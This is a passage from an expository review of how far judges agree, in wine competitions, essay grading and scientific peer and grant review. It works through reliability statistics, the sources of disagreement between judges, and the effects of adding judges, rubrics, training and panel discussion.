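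Bodington applies this to the Judgment of Paris, the 1976 blind tasting at which French judges ranked a Californian white, Chateau Montelena, above white Burgundies. Nine judges scoring from 0 to 20 can produce 794 billion sets of scores for one wine. For most of the ten white wines, more than six billion of those sets add up to the total the wine received. Bodington asks whether the judges' apparent consensus was an illusion produced by chance.

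The number of possible score combinations cannot answer that question, because it would be just as large if the judges were perfectly consistent. It counts all sets of scores equally, including those in which some judges give 0 and others 20. How closely the judges agreed is more informative. Bodington reports correlations for 11 tasters, including two organisers whose scores did not count. The correlations average 0.54 for the nine official judges. If the nine scored independently, the Spearman-Brown formula would give their total a reliability of 0.91. Bodington also concludes that none of the totals looks close to random.

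However, the judges probably did not score independently. They talked during the tasting, and two judges' scores correlate at 1.00, which is hard to explain as coincidence. Each correlation also comes from only ten wines, and in a sample that small, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.86.

As an alternative to totals, Bodington uses a Plackett–Luce model, which considers only the order in which each judge placed the wines. It gives each wine a strength, equal to the probability that a judge would put it first. The probability of a complete order is found by choosing wines one at a time in proportion to the strengths of those that remain. If wines A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then

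probability of the order A, B, C = 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.30

The model estimates each wine's strength by finding the values that make the judges' actual rankings most probable. For the Paris tasting, it puts a French wine, Meursault Charmes, ahead of Chateau Montelena, which had the highest total score but divided the judges more than almost any other wine. Bodington firmly rejected the hypothesis that all ten wines were equally good, but this does not show that the top two differed. Two reasonable methods give different winners from the same scores, so the judges' preference between those two wines was probably too slight to determine which was better.

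### Thirteen competitions

Two panels at the same competition could share rules and an idea of what deserves a medal. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, compared separate competitions, using the results of more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 1,142 (47 per cent) won at least one Gold medal, but 957 of these (84 per cent) won nothing in at least one other competition. The average correlation between two competitions was 0.11.

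According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, the results came from 2003, and at least one other competition had judged 98 per cent of the Gold winners just above average or worse. The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's wine competition called the findings "hogwash."

The 84 and 98 per cent figures exaggerate the disagreement, because a wine entered in many competitions has many chances to do badly in one. Suppose each Gold winner had entered three other competitions, with the same independent chance of winning no medal in each. A 46 per cent chance would be enough for 84 per cent of the winners to miss out on a medal at least once. With five other competitions, 31 per cent would be enough. Under these assumptions, a Gold winner would on average have won a medal in more than half of its other competitions, which is still unimpressive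 for wines that a panel had placed in the top class.

Hodgson compared the number of Golds each wine won with what would be expected by chance. If winning a Gold in one competition makes a wine no more or less likely to win one in another, these numbers should follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For example, if each wine enters four competitions and has a 15 per cent chance of a Gold in each, about 52 per cent of wines will win none, 37 per cent one, 10 per cent two and just over 1 per cent three or four. Hodgson found that the actual numbers were consistent with independence and concluded that chance greatly influences which wines win Gold.

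The correlation of 0.11 does not support the claim that competitions award Golds independently, although the practical difference is small. If each competition gives Golds to 15 per cent of its entries and scores correlate at 0.11, a wine with one Gold has about a 19 per cent chance of another, compared with 15 per cent if Golds were random. A difference that small is easy to miss when comparing medal counts. Competitions may also agree more about poor wines than about excellent ones, which would raise the overall correlation without making Golds more predictable.

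The correlation of 0.11 between competitions is surprisingly low given how well individual judges agree. With Ashton's average consensus of 0.34, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average score of a four-judge panel a reliability of 0.67. Scores from two competitions with such panels should therefore correlate at about 0.67, and a wine that won Gold at one would have about an even chance of winning Gold at the other. Recording only medals loses far too little information to explain the difference between 0.67 and 0.11. A narrow range of quality cannot easily explain it either, because the variance of quality among the entries would have to be about one-seventeenth of that in the studies behind Ashton's average.

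One likely reason is that members of a panel often taste a wine from the same bottle, at the same temperature and after the same preceding wine. Bodington notes that differences in how a wine is prepared may have little effect on relative scores within a panel but can affect the scores of judges who taste it at another time. Anything that raises or lowers all of a panel's scores for one wine will look like agreement about its quality, as discussion within committees probably did at NeurIPS. Competitions could measure the effect by having two of their own panels judge the same wines from different bottles.

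### Different standards for a medal

Competitions also differ in what their medals mean. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compared the rules of five of the largest international competitions.

| Competition | Entries that win a medal | Medal for 86 points | Medal for 90 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | Bronze | Silver |
| International Wine Challenge | 71% | Bronze | Silver |
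| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | Silver | Gold |
| Mundus Vini | 30% | Silver | Gold |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | Silver | Gold |

If Mundus Vini and the International Wine & Spirit Competition judged the same wines and ranked them in exactly the same order, 53 per cent of the wines would win a medal at one and nothing at the other at these medal rates. Different standards could therefore account for some of the contradictory results in Hodgson's data, but they explain much less of the low correlation, which depends little on how strict each competition is.

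Standards can also vary between juries in a single competition. De Nicolò and Dubois analysed scores for 464 dry wines at the 2022 Citadelles du Vin in France, where each wine went to one jury of five. The juries' average scores for red wines ranged from 81.4 to 91.0. Some juries may have been more generous, or they may have received better wines. When De Nicolò and Dubois adjusted the scores to remove differences between juries and judges, 28 of the 77 reds in the medal positions lost their place. The adjustment treats every jury's wines as equally good on average, so it probably penalised some wines for being served alongside other good ones.

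They rescaled each judge's scores to have the same mean and spread, then averaged the five judges' scores for each wine. The variance of such an average depends only on how strongly the judges' scores correlate, so the spread they report implies that two judges on the same jury had an average correlation of about 0.43 for white wines and 0.46 for reds. Both are above Ashton's average of 0.34 and within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 where Bodington found most pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair.

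At this level of agreement, a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one wine is better than another. De Nicolò and Dubois estimate that two wines' averages must differ by about 2 points to be significantly different, so a wine with 91 points is not reliably better than one with 89.5. The correlations above suggest that the required difference is closer to 3 points. But competitions can give a Gold to a wine with 90 points and not to one with 89.5.

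Judges seem to keep these thresholds in mind. Bodington's 2023 review describes an analysis of 8,400 scores given under the OIV system, in which unusually many fell just below 80, 85 and 90. Some judges may first decide that a wine does not deserve a particular medal and then choose a score just below the threshold for it.

### Published critics

Prominent critics agree with one another more than competition judges do. Ashton (2013), in *Is There Consensus Among Wine Quality Ratings of Prominent Critics?*, compared six critics' ratings of red Bordeaux from the 2004 to 2010 vintages. Luxen (2018), in *Consensus between Ratings of Red Bordeaux Wines by Prominent Critics*, reports a correlation of around 0.60 in that study. Stuen, Miller and Stone (2015), in *An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus*, found a similar level of agreement between most pairs of American wine publications in a sample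 of 853 wines from Washington and California.

Critics often know which wine they are tasting, so they may agree partly because they share expectations about famous producers. Stuen and colleagues tested a version of this explanation and found that agreement between publications was unrelated to whether they tasted blind. This is evidence against a large effect of labels, but the study compared only a few publications, which also differ in other ways. Even critics who taste blind may know the region and vintage, or have read other reviews of the wine.

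The critics may also have had an easier task, because red Bordeaux includes both some of the world's most celebrated wines and many modest ones. If competition judges with a consensus of 0.34 tasted wines whose quality had a standard deviation 1.7 times as large, their consensus would rise to 0.60 without any improvement in their judgment. A fair comparison would require critics and competition judges to taste the same wines blind. Repeating some of the wines would also show whether critics are more consistent with themselves, which cannot be determined from the agreement between their published scores.

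## Where does the disagreement come from?

Judges disagree because they differ in leniency and personal taste, and because each judge's scores vary from one occasion to the next (occasion noise). Repeated blind scores can separate taste from noise, but only wine researchers have often collected them. Researchers studying essay grading and peer review have measured how much of a score judges share, and sometimes leniency, but they have nearly always had to treat taste and noise as a single quantity.

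### Taste and inconsistency in wine judging

Ashton's averages, 0.34 for consensus and 0.50 for self-consistency, are enough to divide up the variation in wine scores. Leaving leniency aside, shared quality accounts for 34 per cent of the variation, personal taste for 16 per cent (0.50 − 0.34), and occasion noise for the other 50 per cent. On these figures, about three-quarters of the disagreement between two judges comes from their own inconsistency and the rest from differences in taste.

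Only one study measured both consensus and self-consistency in the same judges, and its result was different. Consensus was 0.41 and self-consistency was 0.73, which makes taste a slightly larger source of disagreement than noise.

| | Ashton's averages | Same judges |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 34% | 41% |
| Personal taste | 16% | 32% |
| Occasion noise | 50% | 27% |
| Consensus if judges had no occasion noise | 0.68 | 0.56 |
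| Reliability, one judge tasting four times | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Reliability, four judges tasting once | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The last two rows show how well the average score would agree with an average obtained the same way from new judges. In both columns, agreement is higher with four judges than with four tastings by one judge, and the difference is larger when taste matters more.

The two answers probably differ because Ashton's averages combine separate studies, so subtracting one from the other compares different judges tasting different wines. Suppose the second column is correct, but the studies of self-consistency happened to use more similar wines. If the variances of shared quality and taste were both 37 per cent as large, self-consistency would drop from 0.73 to 0.50. Consensus about those wines would be 0.28, so taste would account for 22 per cent of the variation. Subtracting a consensus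 of 0.34, measured on other wines, would give only 16 per cent.

The second column avoids this problem, but it comes from a single study, whose judges may have been unusually consistent. The time between tastings also matters. Hodgson's judges at the California State Fair tasted all three glasses of a wine in one flight, so a mood or a cold that lasted all day would have affected all three scores and been mistaken for the judge's taste. Tastings on different days would probably show more occasion noise.

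Neither column shows what the judges' tastes are. Gawel and Godden note that training helps tasters recognise a faulty wine or one typical of its region, but does not guarantee that they will all give the same weight to each aspect of quality. The best evidence of such differences comes from essay grading.

### Five schools of essay readers

Diederich, French and Carlton wanted to find out how people grade when nobody controls their standards. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), they had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives.

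Readers could give any of nine grades. Of the 300 papers, 94 per cent received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

The spread of grades is about what we would expect from the correlation, although it sounds worse. If each reader's grades had a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of 0.31 would leave a standard deviation of about 1.7 among the grades for a single paper. The highest and lowest of 53 such grades would typically be seven or eight grades apart.

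Diederich and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades were more alike than general agreement would explain. They found a substantial core of agreement on merit and five "schools of thought." Each school put most weight on a different quality: ideas, form (how the essay was organised), mechanics (such as grammar and spelling), wording, or flavour (the personal quality of the writing).

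These schools did not simply follow the readers' professions. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with others in their own field. This may just be because the English teachers graded more consistently, since a reader with less occasion noise will correlate better with everyone.

More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader, so the common core and the schools together accounted for less than half. If the five schools were equally large and the average correlation was also 0.31, the core would account for at least 26 per cent of the variation and the schools for at most 24 per cent. At that limit, the grades of two readers would correlate at 0.50 if they were from the same school and at 0.26 if they were from different schools.

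Shared tastes of this kind weaken the case for averaging. At the same limit, the average grades of a panel of five readers from one school would correlate at 0.83 with those of another panel from that school, but only at 0.43 with those of a panel from a different school. Adding more readers from the first school would make its panel look more reliable but hardly improve its agreement with panels from other schools.

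There is fairly good evidence that schools exist, though earlier evidence was weaker. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, also found one large general factor and three weak groups among 20 readers, but acknowledged that the groups could be due to chance. They had only 38 essays, so each correlation had a standard error of about 0.15, compared with about 0.05 for 300 papers.

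The 1961 readers graded each paper once, so their grades don't show how much of their disagreement was taste and how much was noise, meaning inconsistency in a reader's own grading. Eells tested history and geography teachers in 1930 and found a self-consistency of 0.25 to 0.51. If the 1961 readers had matched the top of that range, their grades would divide into 31 per cent shared quality, 20 per cent taste and 49 per cent noise, much like Ashton's averages for wine. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the bottom of the range is lower than the 1961 readers' agreement with one another, which is impossible under the model.

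### Reviewers who weigh criteria differently

Peer reviewers can also agree about every aspect of a paper and still reach different verdicts. Suppose two reviewers both give paper A 9 for novelty and 4 for its experiments, and paper B 5 for novelty and 8 for its experiments. The first reviewer puts 70 per cent of the weight on novelty, which gives overall scores of 7.5 for A and 5.9 for B. The second puts 70 per cent on the experiments and arrives at 5.5 for A and 7.1 for B. The philosopher Carole Lee calls this kind of disparity "commensuration bias."

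Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, studied it using 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from the 2017 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Reviewers had scored each paper from 1 to 10 on originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality, and had also given it an overall score from 1 to 10. Noothigattu and colleagues looked for the single function *f* that best converts the five scores into the overall one, by minimising the sum over all reviews of

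|overall score − *f*(criterion scores)|

The only restriction on *f* is that a higher score on any criterion can never lower the result.

They chose this measure of error by setting three requirements for a simplified case in which every reviewer scores every paper and all agree on the criterion scores. The function should match the reviewers' overall scores when those are unanimous. It should rank one paper at least as high as another if the first paper's overall scores, sorted from best to worst, are each at least as high as the second's. And no reviewer should be able to pull the result towards their own opinion by misreporting it. Within the family of measures they considered, only the sum of absolute errors meets all three requirements. In the simplified case, minimising that sum gives each paper the median of its overall scores.

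On average, a reviewer's overall scores were 0.47 points away from the function's, which is small compared with the total disagreement between reviewers. In the NeurIPS calibration model, which also uses scores out of 10, everything except shared quality has a variance of 1.51, equivalent to an average gap of about 1 point. If the two conferences were similar, differences in weighting would account for at most about a quarter of that variance. Most of the disagreement would come from reviewers giving the same paper different scores on the individual criteria.

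This estimate could be too high or too low. The 0.47 points include leniency and occasion noise as well as differences in weighting, which makes weighting look more important than it is. But a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper may lower its criterion scores to match, which would hide a difference in weighting.

Some evidence of this comes from grant review. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked experienced reviewers to score summaries of invented proposals from 1 (best) to 9. The description of the research environment was the same in several versions, yet reviewers gave it an average score of 1.95 when only the scientific approach was weak and 3.01 when the investigator was weak too.

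Noothigattu and colleagues also replaced each reviewer's overall score with the one their function produced, and took the median for each paper. Accepting the 649 papers with the highest medians would have kept 79.2 per cent of the papers that IJCAI accepted and replaced about 135. Unusual weightings may not explain all 135 replacements, because the conference's chairs were free to depart from the scores.

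Estimating each reviewer's own weights would show more directly how much reviewers differ, but most had scored seven papers or fewer, too few to estimate weights for five criteria. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applied the same method to the grades people gave to reviews, and compared one function for everyone with a separate function for each type of evaluator. The separate functions fitted no better, with an average error of 0.465 compared with 0.456 for the single function. An evaluator's role was a poor guide to what they valued, as profession was for the essay readers.

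### Co-authors who disagree about their own papers

Reviewers may disagree because they read papers quickly or do not know the subject well enough. One way to test this is to ask people who know the papers thoroughly. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed researchers about the papers they had submitted to NeurIPS in 2021. Shortly after the deadline, they asked everyone with more than one submission to rank their papers by scientific contribution, without discussing their answers with co-authors.

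The survey produced 1,357 comparisons in which two co-authors had ranked the same two papers. When neither called it a tie, they disagreed about which paper was better 32 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34 per cent of the time. This rate is not directly comparable with the 32 per cent at which co-authors disagreed, although Rastogi and colleagues describe the two as similar. An accepted and a rejected paper usually differ more in quality than two papers chosen at random, so they should be easier to rank. If opinions follow a normal distribution, the 32 per cent implies a correlation of about 0.54 between two co-authors, and the 34 per cent implies one of only about 0.33 between an author and the reviewing committee. Co-authors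 therefore seem to agree with each other considerably more than they agree with committees.

Co-authors also seem to agree better than two reviewers do when ties are left out, but hardly better if each tie is replaced with a coin toss. With a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 to 0.32, two reviewers would rank a random pair of papers in opposite orders about 40 per cent of the time. The journal version, *How do authors’ perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors’ perceptions*, reports that co-authors agreed in 41.8 per cent of all comparisons and disagreed in 19.7 per cent. In the other 38.5 per cent, at least one of them gave a tie. With coin tosses in place of ties, they would have disagreed 39 per cent of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.34.

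Leniency cannot explain the disagreement between co-authors. Authors were lenient towards their own work. Their median estimate of a paper's chance of acceptance was 70 per cent, while the conference accepted 25.8 per cent. But being equally generous to all of their papers would not change how they ranked them. Attachment to particular papers is harder to rule out, because an author may favour the paper on which they did most of the work. Another weakness is that the survey received only 35.5 per cent of the possible rankings.

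Authors do not seem to know in advance where reviewers' preferences will differ from their own. They expected the conference to favour the paper they considered worse in only 7.4 per cent of the pairs they ranked without a tie. Rastogi and colleagues found that authors' forecasts of acceptance disagreed with the decisions at a very similar rate to their quality rankings. If reviewers had well-known tastes that authors did not share, the forecasts should have been more accurate than the rankings.

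Rastogi and colleagues argue that if papers had a true quality, their authors would be the people most likely to know it, or at least to know how the papers compare. They suggest in Communications of the ACM that judging papers may be a task with "no objective right answer." The survey does not establish this, because co-authors would also disagree if every paper had a true quality that each of them perceived with some error. But people who had worked on the papers for months still often ranked them differently, which suggests that asking reviewers to read more carefully would leave much of the disagreement in place.

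### The missing second review

The co-authors ranked their papers only once, so their disagreement could reflect lasting opinions or passing ones. Research on reviewers, including Cortes and Lawrence's analysis of the 2014 NeurIPS scores, has the same limitation, because reviewers almost never judge the same paper twice blind.

As a result, a conference reviewer's self-consistency could be almost anywhere from about 0.3 to 1. If it is close to 1, reviewers have firm opinions and a paper's outcome depends on who reads it. If it is 0.3, a reviewer's score predicts that reviewer's next score for the same paper no better than another reviewer's score would. Both possibilities fit the disagreement between the NeurIPS committees equally well.

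Schmaling and Gallo tested how well grant reviewers repeat their own scores and found no earlier report on the question. They had 605 reviewers score a summary of an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses. Two weeks later, 83 of them scored the same summary again, this time using verbal labels such as "exceptional" instead of numbers so that they would be less likely to recall their first answer. The intraclass correlation between the two overall scores was 0.61.

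All 83 reviewers scored the same proposal, so differences in quality could not contribute to this correlation. It is therefore not comparable with the 0.50 for wine judges, which measures how consistently a judge tells different wines apart. The correlation means that about 61 per cent of the variation between reviewers lasted for two weeks, and 39 per cent was occasion noise. The lasting part combines leniency with personal taste. Women gave the proposal slightly better scores than men (1.81 against 2.03, where lower is better), but gender accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation.

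Erosheva and colleagues found a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34 for the full range of applications to the National Institutes of Health. If the remaining variation divides in the same way there, 34 per cent of the variation in scores would come from reviewers' shared view of quality, 40 per cent from their individual leniency and taste, and 26 per cent from occasion noise. Lasting differences between reviewers would then matter more than each reviewer's inconsistency, as they did in the study that tested the same wine judges for both.

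One summary is limited evidence for this. Each reviewer also rescored one of three weaker proposals, and the correlations between their two scores were 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62. But only 26 to 30 people scored each proposal, so even where the measured correlation was zero, the true value could be nearly 0.4. Some reviewers may also have remembered their earlier scores despite the change of scale. The summaries listed each proposal's strengths and weaknesses, so reviewers could not notice a flaw on one reading and miss it on the next. Occasion noise is therefore probably larger when reviewers read the full application.

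## What makes judges agree more?

Adding judges is the most dependable way to make a verdict reliable, and usually the most expensive. Rubrics and training can make judges agree more, sometimes by narrowing the range of qualities they judge. Discussion increases agreement within a panel but does little to increase agreement between panels.

### More judges

The Spearman-Brown formula can be rearranged to give the number of judges needed. If one judge has a reliability of *r* and the target is *R*, then

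number of judges = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

For a target of 0.9, this is 9(1 − *r*)/*r*. The table below applies the formula to four kinds of judging. The lowest reliability comes from *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026), which fitted a model to the first-round reviews of 40,458 papers submitted to ICLR 2027.

| Judging | Reliability of one judge | Judges for 0.75 | Judges for 0.90 | Judges for 0.95 |
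|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027, before discussion | 0.19 | 13 | 39 | 81 |
| NeurIPS, 2014 | 0.29 | 8 | 22 | 47 |
| Wine, Ashton's average | 0.34 | 6 | 18 | 37 |
| ASAP essays | 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The ICLR figure was higher in 2023, at 0.27. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, but the ratings of different papers had become more similar, which makes the papers harder to rank.

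Three markers per essay is practical, but 39 reviewers per paper is not. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that, at three hours a review, the first round for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years. With 39 reviews per paper, it would have taken about 2,400. Even going from the 3.1 reviews per paper that ICLR had collected by early November to the previous year's 3.9 would take about 50 more working years. In their simulation, that increase raises the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32 per cent by shared quality from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent.

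A finer rating scale would take much less effort. ICLR went from six rating levels to four in 2027, and with three reviews on four levels, 21 per cent of the simulated papers had an average score exactly at the cut-off. In the simulation, the new scale lowered the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance by about 2 percentage points, nearly as much as the loss of reviews did. The simulation probably exaggerates this effect, because it breaks ties at random, whereas a real area chair can read the reviews.

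Extra judges are easier to justify for grants, because reviewing is a small part of the total cost. In *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) studied 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. Reviewing accounted for 9 per cent of the cost of the funding round. Applicants bore 85 per cent, mostly through the time they spent on their proposals, which was a median of 22 working days each.

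Graves and colleagues simulated panels of 7, 9 and 11 members by repeatedly sampling real panel members' scores. They counted a decision as sound if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the proposal's rank lay entirely on one side of the funding line. Panels of 11 made the greatest number of sound decisions, and each additional sound decision cost 18,541 Australian dollars, or 3 per cent of the average grant.

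They also report that 59 per cent of funded proposals would sometimes have missed out. A proposal needs only one unlucky draw among many to count, so this is a much looser measure than a flip rate. But the simulation treats panel members as independent, although most had heard the same two colleagues present the proposal. An entirely new panel would probably differ more than the simulated ones did.

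One panel of six wine judges appears to have been far more reliable than the table predicts. Lawless, Liu and Goldwyn (1997), in *Evaluation of wine quality using a small-panel hedonic scaling method*, found that the panel's mean scores correlated at 0.90 when it repeated its judgments, compared with 0.53 for the average member. The table implies that reaching 0.90 should take 18 judges.

The two numbers measure different things. The 0.90 measures the panel's self-consistency, because the same six people judged the wines both times and any personal tastes that remained in their average affected both results. If the judges had a consensus of 0.34 and a self-consistency of 0.53, the model from the first section would predict 0.83 for the same panel at a second tasting, but only 0.76 for a different panel of six. If the judges had no differences in taste, both figures would be 0.87. Six judges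 may therefore be enough for a winery that wants consistent opinions from its own tasters, but a competition that wants its medals to reflect what other judges would think needs a larger panel.

### Rubrics and training

Controlled comparisons show smaller gains from rubrics and training than the high agreement among ASAP markers suggests. Those markers also had anchor papers and a wide range of essays, which may have raised their agreement.

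*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Weigle, 1998) compared eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters of essays by learners of English, before and after training. Before training, the inexperienced raters were more severe and less consistent. Training narrowed the gap between the groups and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Weigle concluded that training is better at making a rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give the same score. This still helps an examination board, which can correct a predictable difference in leniency by adding or subtracting marks but cannot correct occasion noise that way.

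Rubrics may also fail to focus judges on the intended criteria. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing* (2010), Rezaei and Lovorn wrote two answers to the same question. One was fluent and correctly spelled but left part of the question unanswered, while the other answered it fully but contained many language errors. Participants graded an answer first without a rubric and then with one. Even with the rubric, the mechanics of the writing influenced them more than its content did. Rezaei and Lovorn concluded that a rubric may not improve reliability unless its users have learned how to apply it.

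Grant reviewers seem to agree more when they have learned what the numbers on their scale mean. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review of changes that funders have tried, includes a study by Sattler and colleagues in which public health professors scored summaries of proposals, some after watching a short training video about the NIH's scoring scale. The video increased agreement among both new and experienced reviewers. The task was easier than real reviewing because each summary already described the proposal's merits, and the reviewer only had to find the matching number. This kind of training can remove disagreement about the scale, but probably not about whether an experiment is convincing.

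Critics often object that rubrics can raise agreement by leaving out part of what matters. To see how large this effect could be in a simplified case, suppose an essay's merit is the sum of two unrelated qualities, accuracy of language and strength of ideas, which vary equally. Two markers who judge accuracy agree at 0.9, and two who judge ideas agree at 0.3. The table compares a broad rubric that adds the two judgments with a narrow one that counts only accuracy.

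| | Broad rubric | Narrow rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two markers | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with merit, one marker | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with merit, average of four | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with merit, unlimited markers | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The narrow rubric doubles the agreement between markers, but one marker's score measures merit no better than it does under the broader rubric. With four markers the narrow rubric is clearly worse, because averaging reduces the noise in judgments of ideas, and the narrow rubric leaves ideas out. In this example, a school that can afford only one marker can measure merit equally well with either rubric, but under the narrow one its students will learn to write accurately without learning to develop their ideas.

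### Discussion inside a panel

Many panels discuss their scores before deciding, which can increase agreement within a panel without increasing agreement between panels. Suppose one panel of three gives a proposal 8, 5 and 5, and another gives it 6, 5 and 4, so their averages are 6 and 5. If discussion leads all members to adopt their panel's average, they agree perfectly within each panel, but the two panels are still a point apart. When the correlation between single reviewers is 0.29, this process raises the correlation within a panel to 1 but leaves the correlation between the averages of two such panels at 0.55. Discussion improves reliability between panels only if it moves both towards the same answer, for instance because someone in each notices the same flaw.

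Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this with 42 experienced reviewers. The reviewers sat on four panels, which drew on the same pool of 25 NIH applications. Before each panel met, three of its members scored each of its applications. The panel then discussed only the half with the best scores, as NIH panels do. Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

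| | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, assigned reviewers | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| After discussion, assigned reviewers | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| After discussion, whole panel | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Some of the agreement within panels comes from NIH procedure. After the discussion, the three reviewers announce their final scores, and the other members normally keep theirs within that range. Reviewers also worked out together what the scores meant. Pier and colleagues counted 71 times when someone explained or challenged a score. Different panels may settle on different meanings for the same score.

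The decline in agreement between panels is less convincing. The first row includes applications that panels dropped without discussion, and the other two rows cannot, so the final scores cover a narrower range of quality. Pier and colleagues also compared scores for the same 12 applications before and after discussion, and found that the average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring panels grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points on the nine-point scale. But for each application they counted only the panels that had discussed it, whose reviewers had all started with fairly good scores for it. When the other panels' preliminary scores are included, the gap before discussion was also 1.31, although a gap across more panels will tend to be wider. The data are good evidence that discussion did not increase agreement between panels, but only weak evidence that it reduced agreement.

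Two studies of real funding schemes support the first conclusion. Pier and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels that each assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Panel discussion did not improve the reliability of the reviewers' independent assessments. Obrecht, Tibelius and D'Aloisio (2007), in *Examining the value added by committee discussion in the review of applications*, studied research fellowships for which two committee members scored each proposal in depth before the whole committee met. They concluded that the meeting did not make the process fairer or more effective than it could have been with the two initial scores alone.

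Such comparisons could miss one benefit of meetings. Oxley (2025) argues in *Meetings that matter* that reviewers read applications more systematically when they expect to defend their opinions in front of colleagues, because their reputation is at stake. The reviewers in these studies already expected a meeting when they gave their first scores, so those scores would already reflect any improvement in their preparation. Testing Oxley's explanation would require some reviewers who don't expect to meet.

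Conference reviewers also converge, and a randomised trial has ruled out a large effect from reviewers following whoever speaks first. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. For 1,544 papers at the machine-learning conference ICML, they asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to open the discussion, then asked the other to join in. This changed who spoke first without much changing who took part. On a six-point scale, the reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 in the positive-first group and 2.76 in the negative-first group.

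The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the group with positive openers and 25 per cent in the group with negative ones. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference could easily be chance. In both groups, the average score for a paper hardly changed, while the standard deviation of its scores fell by about a fifth. Reviewers apparently move their scores towards each other's, as in the example of the two panels. Stelmakh and colleagues also describe a study of medical care by Hofer and colleagues (2000), in which discussion raised agreement within pairs of reviewers but not between reviewers from different pairs.

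At ICLR, reviewers can change their scores after authors have replied to the reviews and reviewers have seen one another's opinions. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from before and after this stage in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers left at least three-quarters of their scores unchanged and raised nearly all the rest. Apart from a reviewer's own initial score, the best predictor of a rise was the average score from the other reviewers. Reviewers may have been conforming, or the others may have been right. The study had no comparison group of reviewers who could not see their colleagues' scores.

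The average gap between reviewers fell by only 9 to 10 per cent, yet Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 in 2025. The correlation can rise this much because it also depends on how far apart the papers are. For example, a variance of 15 between papers and 85 within them gives a correlation of 0.15. Reducing the gaps between reviewers by a tenth lowers the variance within papers to about 69, which would raise the correlation only to 0.18. But Arbuzov and colleagues report that the variance between papers also doubled, which brings the correlation to 30/99, or 0.30. Most of the increase came from reviewers raising scores for papers that the conference later accepted.

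This may help explain why, at NeurIPS in 2014, reviewers on the same committee agreed with each other far more than the two committees did. A committee that widens the gap between its favourites' scores and those of the other papers will appear to have found a large difference in quality, even if its members change their scores for any one paper only a little.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated the effect of convergence alone. They generated first-round reviews, then replaced each score with a final score from a real review that had started at the same level and at a similar distance from the other reviewers. This added no new information about the paper. For 2025, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32 per cent by shared quality fell from 61.3 to 57.7 per cent. The simulation leaves out the way real replies can correct a reviewer's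 mistake, but it shows that agreement can rise after discussion while the selection gets worse.

A panel can benefit from discussion and still measure reliability if it records every member's score before anyone speaks. However, organisers would probably make better decisions by using the meeting time for more independent reviews, except where reviewers disagree about a fact that one of them can check.

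### Choosing the judges

Inviting back only the most consistent judges may do little to improve a wine competition's results. In Hodgson's data from the California State Fair, judges' consistency in one year correlated at −0.01 with their consistency in the next, among 26 judges who took part in successive years.

Judges may still differ in skill despite that result. With 26 judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between years runs from about −0.40 to 0.38, and each year's test used only four wines. If a four-wine test had a reliability of 0.2, the correlation would be about 0.2, well inside the interval. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reliability would then rise to 0.5 with 16 wines and about 0.69 with 36. An organiser could select judges using the longer test, but not using one flight.

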